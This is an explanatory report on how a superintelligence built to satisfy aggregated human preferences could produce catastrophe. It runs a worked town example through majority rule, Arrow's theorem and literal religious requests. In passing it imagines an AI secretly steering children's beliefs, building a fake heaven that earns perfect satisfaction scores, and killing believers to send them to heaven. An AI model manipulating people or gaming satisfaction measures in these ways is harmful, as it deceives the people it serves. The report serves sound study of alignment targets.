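# How a superintelligence could fail by satisfying the combined preferences of people whose values conflict

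## The problem and a worked example

In the literature on AI safety, a superintelligence is an AI far more capable than any human at almost every task. Nobody has built one, but people who think somebody might build one have long asked what goal it should have. One popular family of answers is that it should do what everybody affected wants, whether that means all of humanity or a smaller population. These answers are attractive because they give no special place to the people who build the machine. But any large population wants incompatible things. For example, billions of people belong to rival religions, and some of them want their own religion's rules to bind everyone.

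To turn "do what people want" into a goal, designers must decide how the AI learns what each person wants and how it combines those wishes into one decision. A rule for combining them is called a preference aggregation rule. Majority voting is one example, and another is adding up how strongly people feel about each option. In *A problem shared by many different alignment targets*, Thomas Cederborg, who publishes on the forum LessWrong, calls any AI with such a goal a "group AI", whichever rule it uses. He argues that no group wish exists until somebody picks the rule. People also disagree about which rule to use. Two reasonable-sounding rules can turn the same people's wishes into opposite instructions, and no further fact settles which instruction the group "really" gave.

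### An AI that makes no mistakes

Much of the worry about advanced AI concerns systems that pursue goals nobody meant to give them. *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (Iason Gabriel, 2020) places that worry in the technical half of the alignment problem, which is how to encode a value or principle so that a machine reliably acts on it. One of the paper's examples of technical failure is chatbots that became abusive once the public could talk to them. The normative half of the problem is which values or principles to encode.

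Conflict between people's preferences belongs to the normative half of the problem, so this report assumes that engineers have solved the technical half. The AI knows exactly what each person wants, understands its goal as its designers meant it, and pursues that goal without error or rebellion. Cederborg makes much the same assumption, because any terrible outcome must then be the fault of the goal itself.

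Assuming perfect obedience is generous. Gabriel doubts what he calls the simple thesis, that engineers could first learn to align an AI and then load whatever values they liked. Reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error to collect more of a numerical reward, resembles moral theories based on maximising something, such as utilitarianism. It is less clear how to use it for theories based on rights, under which certain acts are forbidden whatever the total. If Gabriel is right, some proposed goals would be much harder to install than others, a difference we overlook when we assume perfect obedience.

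### Kinds of preference

A stated preference is what a person says they want. An extrapolated preference is what they would want if they knew more and had reasoned longer. The reference site Arbital gives an example in *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*. A friend asks you for orange juice, but there is none in the refrigerator, so you bring lemonade because you think they would have wanted it had they known. Extrapolation can also add arguments and self-knowledge. Someone bent on revenge against a rival family might give it up after a long talk about what revenge does to civilizations. Someone who campaigns to outlaw green shoes, sincerely believing they are motivated by kindness, might stop after seeing how much of their motive was bitterness towards the people who wear them.

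The green-shoe campaign also expresses a preference about others, which is a wish about how other people live, what they believe or how well they do. Philosophers also call this an external preference. A believer's wish to keep a weekly day of rest is about their own life, but a wish for every shop in town to close that day is about the shopkeepers too. Gabriel gives the example of people's views on other people's sexuality, and warns that an AI that simply counted such wishes could restrict the freedom or happiness of the people they concern. Many preferences about others are benign, such as the wish that strangers should not starve.

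The dangerous kind of preference is a hostile one, in which a person wants others to come to harm for its own sake. It differs from a threat, which a person drops once it no longer benefits them. Cederborg mentions the belief that heretics deserve eternal torture in hell, and says that it is common for people to value hurting others in this way. He offers no survey to support this, but the argument can hold even if such wishes are rare. If one person in a million had one, a world of eight billion would contain about 8,000 such people.

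The revenge example suggests that some hostile preferences would disappear under extrapolation. But Gabriel, following David Hume, points out that full information and flawless practical reasoning are compatible with any final end, including harm to oneself or others. A person can know every relevant fact about the people they hate and still hate them. How often that would happen is an open empirical question, and an important one for any proposal that relies on what people would want after reflection.

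### A town of 100 people

A small example makes it possible to run different rules on the same conflict. A town has 100 residents. Of these, 51 belong to faith A, 39 belong to faith B, 9 have no religion (N), and 1 is a fanatic (F), meaning someone whose hostile preference or ideal no cost to others would make them give up. A superintelligence will carry out exactly one of four options:

- Law A for all: everyone lives under the religious law of A, permanently.
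- Law B for all: everyone lives under the religious law of B, permanently.
- Tolerance (T): residents live by their own faith or by none, and nobody may impose a faith on anybody else.
- Punishment (P): the AI makes everyone except F suffer.

The table gives each resident's utility, a number for how much that person wants an outcome. Higher is better.

| Option | Each member of A (51) | Each member of B (39) | Each member of N (9) | F (1) |
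|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law A for all | 10 | −50 | −50 | 0 |
| Law B for all | −50 | 10 | −50 | 0 |
| Tolerance (T) | 9 | 9 | 10 | 0 |
| Punishment of everyone but F (P) | −1,000 | −1,000 | −1,000 | 10 |

The figures are fictional, and F belongs to no real faith. A real town would also have dissenters inside each religion and far more than four options.

Members of A rate the law of A at 10 and tolerance at 9. Under tolerance they can already live by their own law, so the extra point comes entirely from a mild preference that other people live by it too. The −50 is mostly about having to live under somebody else's religious law. F is indifferent between the two laws and tolerance, and cares only about P. Ninety-nine of the 100 residents rate tolerance at 9 or 10, so an outsider with no stake in the town would probably choose it at once. The example tests which aggregation rules also choose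 it.

A vote uses only the order of the figures in each column. Adding the figures across residents also uses their size, and assumes that a point for one person is worth the same as a point for another. Economists call this an interpersonal comparison, and whether anyone can make one is disputed.

### Why power changes the stakes

Suppose first that the town has no superintelligence, just a council and a police force. The members of A are a majority and could vote in their law, which would gain each of them 1 point over tolerance. But the other residents might fight back. If there were even a one in ten chance of a feud in which each member of A would lose 20 points, the expected loss would be 2 points, twice the gain. The members of A would then leave their neighbours alone, even if they were purely selfish.

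Cederborg makes the same argument about ordinary politics in general. No one in a normal state can suddenly start oppressing 49% of the population without harm or risk to themselves, and a majority that barely cares about persecution will not vote for a policy that leads to civil war. Democracies do mistreat minorities, but rarely without some harm or risk to the majority.

Another check is that oppression needs many people to carry it out. In *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI*, the research organisation Forethought observes that accountable government rests partly on officials and soldiers who refuse or delay plainly unlawful orders. During South Korea's constitutional crisis of 2024, various military commanders refused orders, and Forethought thinks this probably prevented something worse. Large bureaucracies are also hard to direct, which has limited what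 governments can do. AI systems that replace the officials and soldiers could remove both limits.

If a superintelligence could reshape the world against resistance, as is usually assumed, it would remove these checks. The feud could no longer succeed and no police officer would have to agree, so the one-point difference between law A and tolerance would be enough to act on. The change is even greater for F. One person against 99 could never have brought about P, but a superintelligence could, so whether P happens would depend on the aggregation rule.

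Anthropic, the company that makes the AI model Claude, has tried to build something like the refusing soldier into its model. *Corporations Constituting Intelligence*, an article on the California Law Review's site, quotes a passage from Anthropic's constitution for Claude that compares the model to a soldier who refuses to fire on peaceful protesters. Under the passage, Claude should refuse to help concentrate power illegitimately, even if Anthropic asks. An AI with the sole goal of doing what the group wants has no such independent conscience. It would refuse only where the goal required it, so any protection that laws, costs and reluctant officials used to provide has to be part of the goal. Cederborg doubts that constraints outside the goal would hold, because a clever enough AI would be good at finding ways around them. He thinks an individual's safety depends on what the AI's goal contains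 about that individual, and on whether they had any say in it.

### What counts as a catastrophe

A rule fails catastrophically, in the sense used here, if it leads to death, lasting subjection or extreme suffering for many people, or to permanent lock-in, which means fixing present values or institutions so firmly that later generations cannot change them. Some people lose out under every political arrangement, so disappointment alone, such as F getting 0 from tolerance, is not a catastrophe.

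By this standard, law A is a catastrophe for the 49 residents outside faith A, who would live under it with no prospect of repeal or escape. Law B is a catastrophe for the 61 residents outside faith B. Both counts include F, though F would not mind either law. P is the worst by a wide margin. The −1,000 stands for an outcome in which the victims might well prefer death. In *A short summary of what I have been posting about*, Cederborg similarly describes the result of one flawed goal as massively worse than extinction.

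Lock-in can be a disaster even when everyone alive approves. Arbital gives the example of the ancient Greeks, who would have told a superintelligence to aim for glorious deaths in battle. Their descendants would have had to live with that. Modern convictions may look no better in a thousand years. Tolerance could be locked in as well, so the worked example treats T as an arrangement that the residents remain free to revise.

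### Whether the question matters yet

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, think this discussion is premature. In *Aligned to whom?*, on If Anyone Builds It, the companion site to their 2025 book, they argue that nobody can currently put any particular goal into an AI, so it makes no difference which goal would be ideal, and that a rush to build superintelligence would kill everyone regardless. They call choosing between human values "a problem that, frankly, we would love to have". They also think that putting this choice first does harm, because talking about what to do with a superintelligence makes it sound like a prize for whoever gets there first, which feeds a race. Their tentative answer for a safer time is coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), under which an AI would act on the wishes people would share if they knew more.

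Cederborg and a co-author who signs as Chi had already argued for working on the question now in *The case for more Alignment Target Analysis (ATA)* (2024). They argue that successfully giving an AI a flawed goal is a risk of its own, and that there may be no time to study goals later. In their main scenario, a coalition of governments that are normally adversaries controls an obedient AI that can shut down every competing project, which in principle gives them unlimited time to think. But one member faces an election, another leader's term is running out, and the coalition may not hold together. So the governments take a calculated risk and launch an autonomous AI with whichever goal looks best at that moment, even a flawed one if nobody has found the flaw by then.

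Flaws like this can go unnoticed for a long time. One version of CEV gave extra influence to people who want to hurt others, and according to Cederborg, the flaw went undetected for more than a decade. Yudkowsky accepted the criticism in a note added to the Arbital page in 2023.

Readers of *The case for more Alignment Target Analysis (ATA)* raised some fair objections. One doubted that governments and armed forces would ever hand power irreversibly to an AI, even one that they believed shared their values. Cederborg hopes they would be that sceptical, but would not rely on it if they were deciding in a hurry and the proposal had no known defect. Another reader thought that nobody should build an autonomous superintelligence at all. Cederborg replies that the analysis helps opponents too, because showing that a project would end horribly if it succeeded is a valid argument against it, even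 if success is impossible.

The disagreement is narrower than it looks. Cederborg grants that studying goals would not stop an AI from ignoring its intended goal and causing extinction for unrelated reasons. Yudkowsky and Soares grant that the choice of goal would be important once somebody could make an AI reliably pursue it. They disagree about the timing and side effects of studying goals. One worry is that this work would encourage racing, but it may also discourage it, since a government that learns its preferred goal would end in disaster has less reason to race.

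## Taking religious requests literally

The most direct way to build an AI that does what people want is to have it grant their preferences exactly as stated. Religious requests are a hard test of this approach because many depend on claims that believers dispute among themselves and nobody knows how to check.

### What believers want for other people

Hackett, Stonawski and colleagues (2025) estimate that 75.8% of the world's population identified with a religion in 2020. Their report for the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, is titled *How the Global Religious Landscape Changed From 2010 to 2020* and combines more than 2,700 censuses, surveys and other sources. Christians were 28.8% of the world's population, Muslims 25.6%, Hindus 14.9%, Buddhists 4.1%, Jews 0.2% and followers of all other religions 2.2%. No religion comes near the narrow majority that faith A has in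 the town of 100. Many of the censuses and surveys ask something like "What is your religion, if any?", so they record what people call themselves. Someone who answers "Hindu" may or may not want other people to live as Hindus.

Many believers want their religion to shape the law. Pew Research Center's *Comparing Levels of Religious Nationalism Around the World* reports on a survey of nearly 55,000 people in three dozen countries, conducted between January and May 2024. In 35 countries, Pew asked how much influence the main local religious text or teaching should have on national law. In India, 57% of Hindus wanted Hindu teachings to have a great deal of influence, compared with 26% of Muslims. In Brazil, 58% of Christians wanted the Bible to have a great deal of influence, as did 31% of Christians in the United States. Nigeria has two large religions, so Pew asked everyone there about both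 the Bible and the Quran. There, 59% of Muslims but only 17% of Christians wanted the Quran to have a great deal of influence.

The most detailed figures on punishment are older and cover one religion. Pew Research Center's *The World's Muslims* (2013) draws on face-to-face interviews with more than 38,000 Muslims in 39 countries between 2008 and 2012. Those countries are home to about two-thirds of the world's Muslims, but they don't include Iran or Saudi Arabia. One question was whether people favoured or opposed "the death penalty for people who leave the Muslim religion".

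The results are easy to misquote because Pew Research Center's chapter on sharia, or Islamic law, gives the answers only for people who want sharia to be their country's official law. The last column of the table shows their share of all Muslims multiplied by the share of them who favour the death penalty. This is a minimum for Muslims as a whole, because some opponents of sharia may also favour the death penalty.

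| Country | Muslims who want sharia as official law | Sharia supporters who want it to bind non-Muslims | Sharia supporters who favour death for leaving Islam | Minimum share of all Muslims who favour death for leaving Islam |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Afghanistan | 99% | 61% | 79% | 78% |
| Pakistan | 84% | 34% | 76% | 64% |
| Egypt | 74% | 74% | 86% | 64% |
| Indonesia | 72% | 50% | 18% | 13% |
| Kazakhstan | 10% | 19% | 4% | under 1% |

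Answers vary so widely between countries that "what Muslims want" is not a useful summary. Pew put these questions about punishment only to Muslims, so the results are not evidence that Muslims are harsher than anyone else. A person may also favour the penalty without hostility, seeing it as God's command or as a deterrent, and be glad if nobody ever suffered it.

Muslims in the same survey largely approved of religious freedom for others. Pew Research Center asked how free people of other faiths were to practise their religion, and whether that was a good or a bad thing. In 31 of 38 countries, a majority said that other faiths were very free. Of the people who said this, a median of 97% in South Asia and 85% in the Middle East and North Africa called it good. (The median here is the figure for the middle country in the region.)

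In South Asia, most sharia supporters favour the death penalty for leaving Islam, and nearly all Muslims who think people of other faiths are very free to practise their religion think this is good. A person can consistently hold both views if they think Christians should be free to worship but Muslims should not be free to convert. An AI that granted both wishes would protect Christians' worship and kill Muslims who converted to Christianity.

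### Goals that lie beyond death

Geoffrey Miller, an evolutionary psychologist, argues that researchers who talk about aligning AI with human values have largely ignored religion. He thinks one reason is that few of them are religious. In a 2019 survey of people in effective altruism, a charitable movement with close ties to AI safety, 86% described themselves as atheist, agnostic or non-religious. Miller is also an atheist, and says he is no more than 70% confident in any of his arguments on the subject. He estimates that over 80% of people are religious, which is slightly above Pew's count, but his case would be much the same at 75%.

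Researchers often illustrate human values with preferences such as wanting a pizza delivered, or not wanting a vase knocked over or humanity killed. An AI can learn what people want from a pizza delivery because customers complain when the pizza is cold. A devout Christian or Muslim may care far more about reaching heaven than about anything in this life, but the AI can't get feedback from people who have died. Miller asks where engineers would get the training data for such a goal. He argues that if they cannot align an AI with goals like this, they have not solved alignment, because billions of people hold these values most dear.

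The main difficulty with a request for heaven may be that there is no agreed picture of how heaven works, rather than that the dead can't give feedback. People often want things that will happen after they die, such as a good education for their grandchildren, and an AI could plan for those without feedback. It would need only a reliable picture of how the world works. But an AI could know exactly what a believer wanted from heaven and still have no idea how to provide it, or whether anyone could.

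Miller also points out that some traditions teach people to hold their preferences lightly. If an AI asked a devout Buddhist to teach it their preferences, the Buddhist might instead ask for help in escaping the illusion that preferences matter. Buddhism teaches a path of practice that leads out of craving and suffering. An AI that took this request literally could remove craving much faster by altering the person's brain. The person would then want nothing and have no complaints, but few Buddhists would call this enlightenment.

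### "Bring me to heaven"

Pew Research Center's *Believing in Spirits and Life After Death Is Common Around the World* reports that many adults in the countries it covers think there is definitely or probably life after death. Believers disagree about how to reach a good afterlife. Pew's 2013 survey of 39 countries found that, in all but a handful, most Muslims regard Islam as the one true faith leading to eternal life in heaven. People can believe this without wanting anyone else to go to hell, and someone who thinks their neighbours are heading there may be desperate to save them.

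If heaven exists and the AI knows how people get there, a request to go to heaven is much like any other. The AI could help the person live in the way that gets people there, though this might mean telling a lifelong member of one faith to join another. A crude optimiser might decide that the surest method is to kill believers while their faith is strong. The AI in these examples understands what people mean, so it would know that hardly anyone who asks to go to heaven is asking to be killed.

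The case is harder if there is no heaven. The AI could build an imitation by working out what each believer expects and connecting them to a matching virtual world, filled with convincing copies of their dead relatives. The believer would sincerely report that the wish had come true. If the designers had measured success by reported satisfaction, the AI would get a perfect score.

Philosophers distinguish feeling satisfied from having a desire fulfilled, which requires that what the person wanted actually happens. In 1974, Robert Nozick illustrated the difference by imagining a machine that could give people any experiences they liked while they floated in a tank. He thought most people would refuse to plug in for life, because they want to do things and not merely feel as if they had done them. An imitation heaven is open to the same objection, because a believer who asked to be with God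 would only feel as if they were. Some would also regard it as idolatry.

An AI that cared about fulfilment would reject the imitation, but it might then have nothing to offer. Bernard Williams described a man who wants a gin and tonic and thinks the bottle in front of him contains gin, when it contains petrol. A helper who mixed the petrol with tonic would follow his instructions but ignore what he wanted. The helper could fetch real gin instead, but if heaven doesn't exist, the AI has no real heaven to offer in place of the imitation.

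Theories of informed desire, the philosophical counterpart of extrapolation, try to deal with such mistakes. A believer who learned that there was no heaven would presumably stop asking to go there, but we can't infer from their original wish what they would ask for instead. They might want to live much longer, to see their dead parents again (even as copies), or to forget what they had just learned.

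Peter Railton's version of the theory relies on what a fully informed version of you would want for you as you actually are. A believer's informed self might think that the actual believer, who still has their faith and draws comfort from it, would be better off left alone, and might even approve of the imitation. So an appeal to informed desire does not rule out deception, even though the point of consulting the informed self was to avoid the mistake.

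The AI might also never find out whether heaven exists, in which case it might assign heaven a small probability and keep looking for a way to reach it. If the believer values heaven infinitely more than anything on earth, this search could take priority over every other goal. This is a problem for any rule that adds up strengths of preference.

### "Keep my children in the faith"

An AI really could grant the second request. Today, parents who make it are often disappointed. Hackett and colleagues used surveys from 117 countries and territories to compare the religion adults aged 18 to 54 said they grew up with to the one they have now. Most had kept their childhood religion, but for every adult who had grown up without a religion and joined one, 3.2 had grown up with one and left religion altogether.

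A superintelligence could prevent nearly all of these departures without using force. It could choose the children's books and friends, and give them a tutor that noticed each doubt as it formed and gently led them away from it. The children might never know that the AI had kept anything from them. If it checked its work by asking them once they had grown up, they would say they were glad of their upbringing, because the AI had shaped their views.

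While Miller fears that AI will fail to serve religious values, Wei Dai, a computer scientist who writes about AI and philosophy, fears that it will serve them blindly and lock people into their current beliefs because they appear to value faith. If those beliefs are mistaken, nobody would ever be able to find out. As Dai remembers their discussions, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano was much less concerned and doubted that many people would want their AI to do this.

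Christiano may be right about most people. Plenty of religious parents want their children to choose the faith freely, and would be horrified by the tutor. But the survey answers about leaving Islam are some evidence against his view, since a majority of Muslims in several countries would punish leaving with death. Supporting that punishment isn't the same as asking to control what people think, but someone who would execute people for leaving the faith might well welcome a painless way to keep anyone from leaving.

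Much can go wrong in the town even without conflict between neighbours. Suppose it adopts tolerance (T), and every household then asks the AI to keep its children in their parents' religion, or lack of one. T forbids imposing a faith on anyone else, but many people would say that bringing up a child is not imposing, so the AI agrees. If the groups have children at the same rate, there will still be 51 members of A for every 39 members of B in a thousand years. The residents were supposed to remain free to revise T. Their descendants would formally have that freedom, but no one would ever think of using it. The effect would be even stronger for children in a territory run by a single religion.

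The request can also go wrong if the faith is false. Most parents who make the request think their faith is true, and many would presumably not want their child to go on believing it if it were false. Kris McDaniel and Ben Bradley call a desire like this conditional, and argue that it is cancelled when its condition fails. It is then neither satisfied nor frustrated, just as a bet on a horse is void if the race never takes place.

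If they are right and the faith is false, keeping the children in it would do nothing for these parents. But to act on this, the AI would have to rule that the parents' religion is false and cancel their most important wish for that reason. Members of faith A might accept such a ruling about faith B, but they would be unlikely to accept one about their own. Some parents would also want their children to stay in the faith whether or not it was true, perhaps because it holds the family together, so ruling it false would not be grounds for canceling their wish.

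### "Let God's law rule"

Someone who asks for God's law could be asking for whatever God commands or for the particular rules their tradition teaches. They normally see no difference, because they believe that God commands those rules. The AI has to treat the two requests differently if that belief is wrong. If there is no God, or God has issued no laws, the first request gives the AI nothing to enforce. The AI could still carry out the second, but it would be enforcing rules without the one thing that, for the believer, gave them authority.

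In the town, the members of A and the members of B might both sincerely say that they want whatever God commands. If the AI takes them literally, 90 of the 100 residents are asking for the same thing, and they disagree about a fact, namely what God commands. (Whether more knowledge would end such disputes is a large question for proposals based on extrapolated preferences.) The utilities given for the town assume instead that each faith wants its own rules. So whoever decides how the AI should interpret the request also decides whether the town has a conflict of values.

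Even when everyone has the same scripture in mind, somebody has to interpret it. Religious codes contain passages that conflict, and ancient texts do not mention many of the choices a superintelligence would face, such as whether it may run copies of human minds. When Pew Research Center asked Muslims whether sharia has one true interpretation or is open to several, 70% in Tajikistan said one, 72% in Tunisia said several, and opinion in Iraq was almost evenly split. People who believe in a single true interpretation can also disagree about which one it is, and may find that disagreement harder to tolerate.

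They also disagree about who should apply the law. Among people who want sharia as official law, 95% in Egypt thought religious judges should decide family and property disputes, but only 24% in Bosnia-Herzegovina did. If the AI deferred to an existing body of clergy, it would give them permanent power over everybody, including believers who had never accepted their authority. If it let believers vote, it would enforce the majority's opinion, which some would say has nothing to do with God's will. It could interpret the text itself, perhaps better than any scholar, but Miller expects many religious people to find a powerful, soulless machine sacrilegious even if it gives no religious rulings.

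In a follow-up question, Pew Research Center asked people who wanted religious texts to influence the law whether the text or the will of the people should have more influence if the two conflicted. In Bangladesh, 77% of adults chose the Quran. Taken literally, this answer is very awkward for an AI whose job is to do what people want, because a large majority is asking it not to be guided by what people want. If it complied, and most Bangladeshis later changed their minds, it would have to overrule them because of what they, or their parents, had once said.

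It is risky to read that much into a survey answer, though, as Pew Research Center's findings in Sri Lanka show. In Pew's 2022 survey of 13,122 adults in six countries (Lisi, *Religion And National Identity Linked In Southeast Asian Countries*), 80% of Sri Lankan Buddhists wanted national law to be based on Buddhist dharma, a broad term for the Buddha's teachings and the practices that come from them. But in 2024, Pew asked Sri Lankan adults of all religions which should have more influence when dharma and the will of the people conflict, and only 17% chose dharma, while 42% chose the will of the people.

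The two groups of respondents differed somewhat, but Buddhists are such a large majority in Sri Lanka that this can't explain a gap of this size. Most Sri Lankan Buddhists seem to want laws in keeping with their religion and also want the public to have the final say. Corichi (2023) reports that adults in Sri Lanka and the other countries in the 2022 survey also supported religious diversity, on balance. An AI that acted only on their answer about religious law could impose a theocracy on people who never wanted one.

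### Whether the AI should correct mistaken beliefs

If so many requests depend on beliefs that may be false, the AI could try to improve those beliefs before granting the requests. Dai has suggested something like this, while calling the idea half-baked. If people understood what good reasoning is, an aligned AI could encourage it, and people might then give up false religious beliefs and the values based on them.

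Miller objected that this would no longer be alignment, because an aligned AI serves people's values as they are. An AI that serves the values somebody thinks people ought to have is a tool for moral enhancement or, put less kindly, political indoctrination.

Dai replied that encouraging good methods of reasoning is different from encouraging particular conclusions, for example about how to redistribute income. He would accept only the first, and only once people really knew which methods were good. He thinks they are far from knowing this, and would be surprised if they learned it before powerful AI arrives. In practice, he expects indoctrination, because institutions have strong incentives to use AI for it.

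Miller liked the idea of nudging people towards better reasoning, but he doubted that religious people would agree on what better reasoning is. Some would put faith above reason, and revelation above observation. This seems to me the main weakness of Dai's distinction when applied to religion.

Teaching people to reason better works well when they share a standard of good reasoning but apply it badly. In religious disagreements, the standard is part of what people disagree about. A parent who asks the AI to keep a child in the faith may regard lessons in critical thinking as a refusal.

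Under a more modest policy, the AI would leave religious questions alone unless someone asked, answer honestly when they did, and never hide evidence or build counterfeits such as a fake heaven. Children could then hear the case against their parents' religion if they looked for it. But the designers would have to choose that policy. Parents who asked the AI to keep doubts away from their children did not ask for it, and an AI that only grants stated preferences would have no reason to follow it.

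## Majority rule

When people ask a superintelligence for incompatible things, the most familiar way to settle the conflict is to vote. With more than two options, though, there may be no option that more than half the voters rank first, so voting theorists often compare the options two at a time. They call an option that beats every other in these one-to-one votes the Condorcet winner, after the eighteenth-century Marquis de Condorcet.

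The Condorcet criterion requires that an option win if it would beat every other option in a head-to-head majority vote. This conflicts with another attractive principle, that if two groups voting separately would elect the same candidate, they should also elect that candidate when voting together. In *Voting Theory Introduction* (2022), the AI alignment researcher Scott Garrabrant says that most voting theorists would give up the second principle to keep the Condorcet criterion.

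### The town votes

In the town of 100, law A beats tolerance by 51 votes to 48, as F is indifferent and abstains. It beats law B by 51 to 39, as the 9 residents without a religion dislike both laws equally and join F in abstaining. It beats punishment by 99 to 1. Law A is therefore the Condorcet winner, and the AI imposes it permanently.

Compared with tolerance, each member of A gains 1 point, each member of B loses 59 and each person without a religion loses 60. A vote doesn't measure how much each person gains or loses, so the result would be the same if each member of A gained only a hundredth of a point.

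Majority rule does handle the fanatic well. F gets one vote, no matter how intensely F wants punishment. Some rules that take account of intensity give people like F far more power.

### A majority that barely cares

Cederborg gives a harsher version of the case in *A problem shared by many different alignment targets*. He imagines that 51% of people agree about everything and think it would be "sort of nice" if the AI hurt the other 49% as much as possible. Any powerful AI that obeys the Condorcet criterion would do it.

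We can reproduce this in the town by adding a fifth option, H, under which everyone lives by law A and the AI also hurts the 49 outsiders as much as it can. If the members of A rate H at 10.1, a tenth of a point above law A, then H gets at least 51 votes against every other option. In an ordinary state, fear of a feud would deter the members of A.

The argument only requires a majority to prefer one option to each of the others, so it can hold even though no 51% of humanity agrees about everything. Cederborg also suggests that solid majorities might become more important once clever AIs can help people coordinate, especially if many people value sharing the majority's values for its own sake. But he doesn't show that such a majority exists, and with billions of voters and countless options, there may well be no Condorcet winner.

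Garrabrant has proposed a weaker criterion, under which an option must win only if it would beat every lottery over outcomes, as well as every other single option, in a vote. This helps when everyone would rather draw lots than accept the Condorcet winner. Suppose three people want the same house, which is worth 1 to whoever gets it and 0 to the others, while demolishing it is worth 0.2 to each of them. Demolition beats giving the house to any one person by two votes to one, but all three would prefer to draw lots for the house, which is worth an average of 1/3 to each.

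The weaker criterion does nothing for the 49 outsiders. A lottery is worth the average of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. Since H is the best outcome for each member of A, any lottery that might lead to something else is worth less to them. All 51 vote against it, and H wins with certainty. (Settling the vote itself by lot is a different idea, which would give the outsiders something to bargain with.)

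Researchers do propose majority rule for AI, but for uses where less is at stake. Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues (2025) argue in *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* that a language model should give the answer that a majority prefers, and choose the Condorcet winner whenever there is one. An outvoted chatbot user gets an answer they dislike, which is far less serious than being hurt as much as possible.

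Even so, a small version of the problem can arise in existing systems. The Habermas machine, an AI system that helps groups find common ground, drafts statements and picks one with a voting rule that obeys the Condorcet criterion. In *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives*, Chooi, Gölz and colleagues (2026) imagine that it drafts 99 neutral statements and one that insults a minority. If voters see the neutral statements as interchangeable and a slight majority prefers the insult, the insult wins. The machine's developers found that minority opinions influenced the winning statements on average across their experiments, but this doesn't guarantee that they will in any particular group.

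### When there is no majority preference

Since no religion has a worldwide majority, a town without a majority faith may be a better model of humanity. Suppose a second town has 40 members of faith C, 35 of faith D and 25 of faith E. Most residents would vote for tolerance over any single faith's law, because that law would make more than half of them outsiders. But two faiths could ally, impose their rules on the third and divide its property between them.

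| Option | Each member of C (40) | Each member of D (35) | Each member of E (25) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tolerance | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| C and D against E | 10 | 11 | −50 |
| C and E against D | 11 | −50 | 10 |
| D and E against C | −50 | 10 | 11 |

Tolerance loses to all three alliances, by 75 to 25, 65 to 35 and 60 to 40. The alliances also beat one another in a cycle. The alliance of C and D loses to the alliance of C and E, because C gets better terms from E than from D. The alliance of C and E loses to the alliance of D and E, because E gets better terms from D than from C. The alliance of D and E loses to the alliance of C and D, because D gets better terms from C than from E.

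Condorcet described cycles like this in 1785. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014) explains that a cycle can make the result depend on the order in which people compare the options. In this town, if the AI compares two alliances and then compares the winner with the third, the third always wins, so whoever sets the order can choose which faith to sacrifice.

Voting theorists have many rules for breaking cycles, but the rules can give different results. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with 23 voters and three options in which three well-known rules pick three different winners.

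Maura-Rivero and colleagues would have the AI choose at random when there is a cycle, using a method called a maximal lottery. It sets the probabilities so that, averaged over the draw, no rival option gets more votes than the lottery. In the second town, C and E's alliance has a 50% chance, D and E's has 30% and C and D's has 20%. Tolerance has no chance because it loses to all three.

The draw gives a terrible result here, although it may be a sensible way to vary a chatbot's answers to a contested question. It is worth −7.5 points to each member of C, −19.8 to each member of D and −1.7 to each member of E. All 100 residents would be better off with tolerance, which is worth 9 to each of them. The method uses only the numbers of votes, so it can't account for the fact that a person gains 1 or 2 points by joining an alliance but loses 59 by being left out.

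### What Arrow's theorem proves

The economist Kenneth Arrow asked whether any rule could reliably turn individual rankings into a group ranking. His theorem of 1951 applies when there are at least three options and a finite number of people. In the modern version, the rule has to meet five conditions:

- It works whatever rankings people happen to have.
- It always produces a ranking, possibly with ties but never with a cycle.
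- If everyone prefers one option to another, so does the group.
- Nobody is a dictator, whose preference between two options always becomes the group's preference, whatever everyone else wants.
- The group's ranking of two options depends only on how people rank those two, and not on what they think of a third.

Arrow proved that no rule meets all five conditions. Majority voting on two options at a time fails the second, as the second town shows. Conitzer and colleagues conclude that, in general, avoiding dictators and small groups with vetoes requires giving up the fifth condition, so that opinions about a third option can affect how the group ranks the other two.

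The theorem doesn't show that every voting rule leads to catastrophe, or even that every rule will fail on the preferences people actually have. In the first town, majority voting ranks the options without a cycle, with law A first, then tolerance, law B and punishment. Cycles therefore don't cause the catastrophe there, and a rule that never produced a cycle could still choose law A.

Mishra (2023), in *AI Alignment and Social Choice*, draws a stronger conclusion from Arrow's theorem, that no unique voting rule can align AI while respecting democratic norms, which he takes to mean treating everyone's input equally. But majority voting between two options at a time does treat everyone's input equally. The theorem means that such a rule must break at least one of the other conditions, and people can reasonably disagree about which one to give up.

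One solution is to drop the requirement that the rule work for all possible rankings. The economist Duncan Black showed that majority voting produces no cycles if the number of voters is odd and the options can be arranged along a line so that each person likes an option less the further it is from their favourite. Preferences about how many hours shops should close on a holy day might fit this pattern, but preferences about whose holy day it should be probably wouldn't.

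Another way around Arrow's theorem is to use more information. Arrow's framework uses only people's rankings of the options, because he thought it made no sense to add one person's utility to another's. If he was wrong, an AI could count the 59 points that a member of B loses under law A. The theorem does not rule out methods that add up strengths of preference, though they have other problems.

### Supermajorities

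The obvious way to protect the 49 outsiders is to require more than a bare majority. With a two-thirds threshold, law A fails in the first town. A superintelligence could apply that threshold as faithfully as any election official if the threshold were part of its goal.

But the AI has to do something when no option reaches the threshold. If the default is tolerance, the 51 members of A cannot replace it. If the default is law A, the 48 people who prefer tolerance cannot replace it either. So whoever chooses the default gains a great deal of power, because the threshold makes their choice hard to replace, whether it is good or bad.

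A supermajority requirement also does little to protect small minorities. If faiths A and B agreed to outlaw unbelief, their 90 votes would meet even a 90% threshold. Raising the threshold to 100% would protect the 9 residents without a religion, but it would also let F veto any proposal. Even a two-thirds threshold lets 34 people block a proposal that 66 support, so it would be odd to call the system majority rule.

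Chooi and colleagues propose a more flexible safeguard, the proportional veto core, based on earlier work by the economist Hervé Moulin. It gives larger groups more power to block options. For example, a group with 30% of voters can block any option if its members agree that more than 70% of the alternatives are better.

In the first town, with H on the list, this removes H but not law A. The 49 outsiders all prefer law A, law B and tolerance to H. Those three options make up 60% of the list, and a group of their size needs more than 51%. But the 48 residents who prefer tolerance to law A agree on no other improvement over law A. Tolerance is only 20% of the list and they need more than 52%, so law A remains, and a majority vote among the remaining options would choose it.

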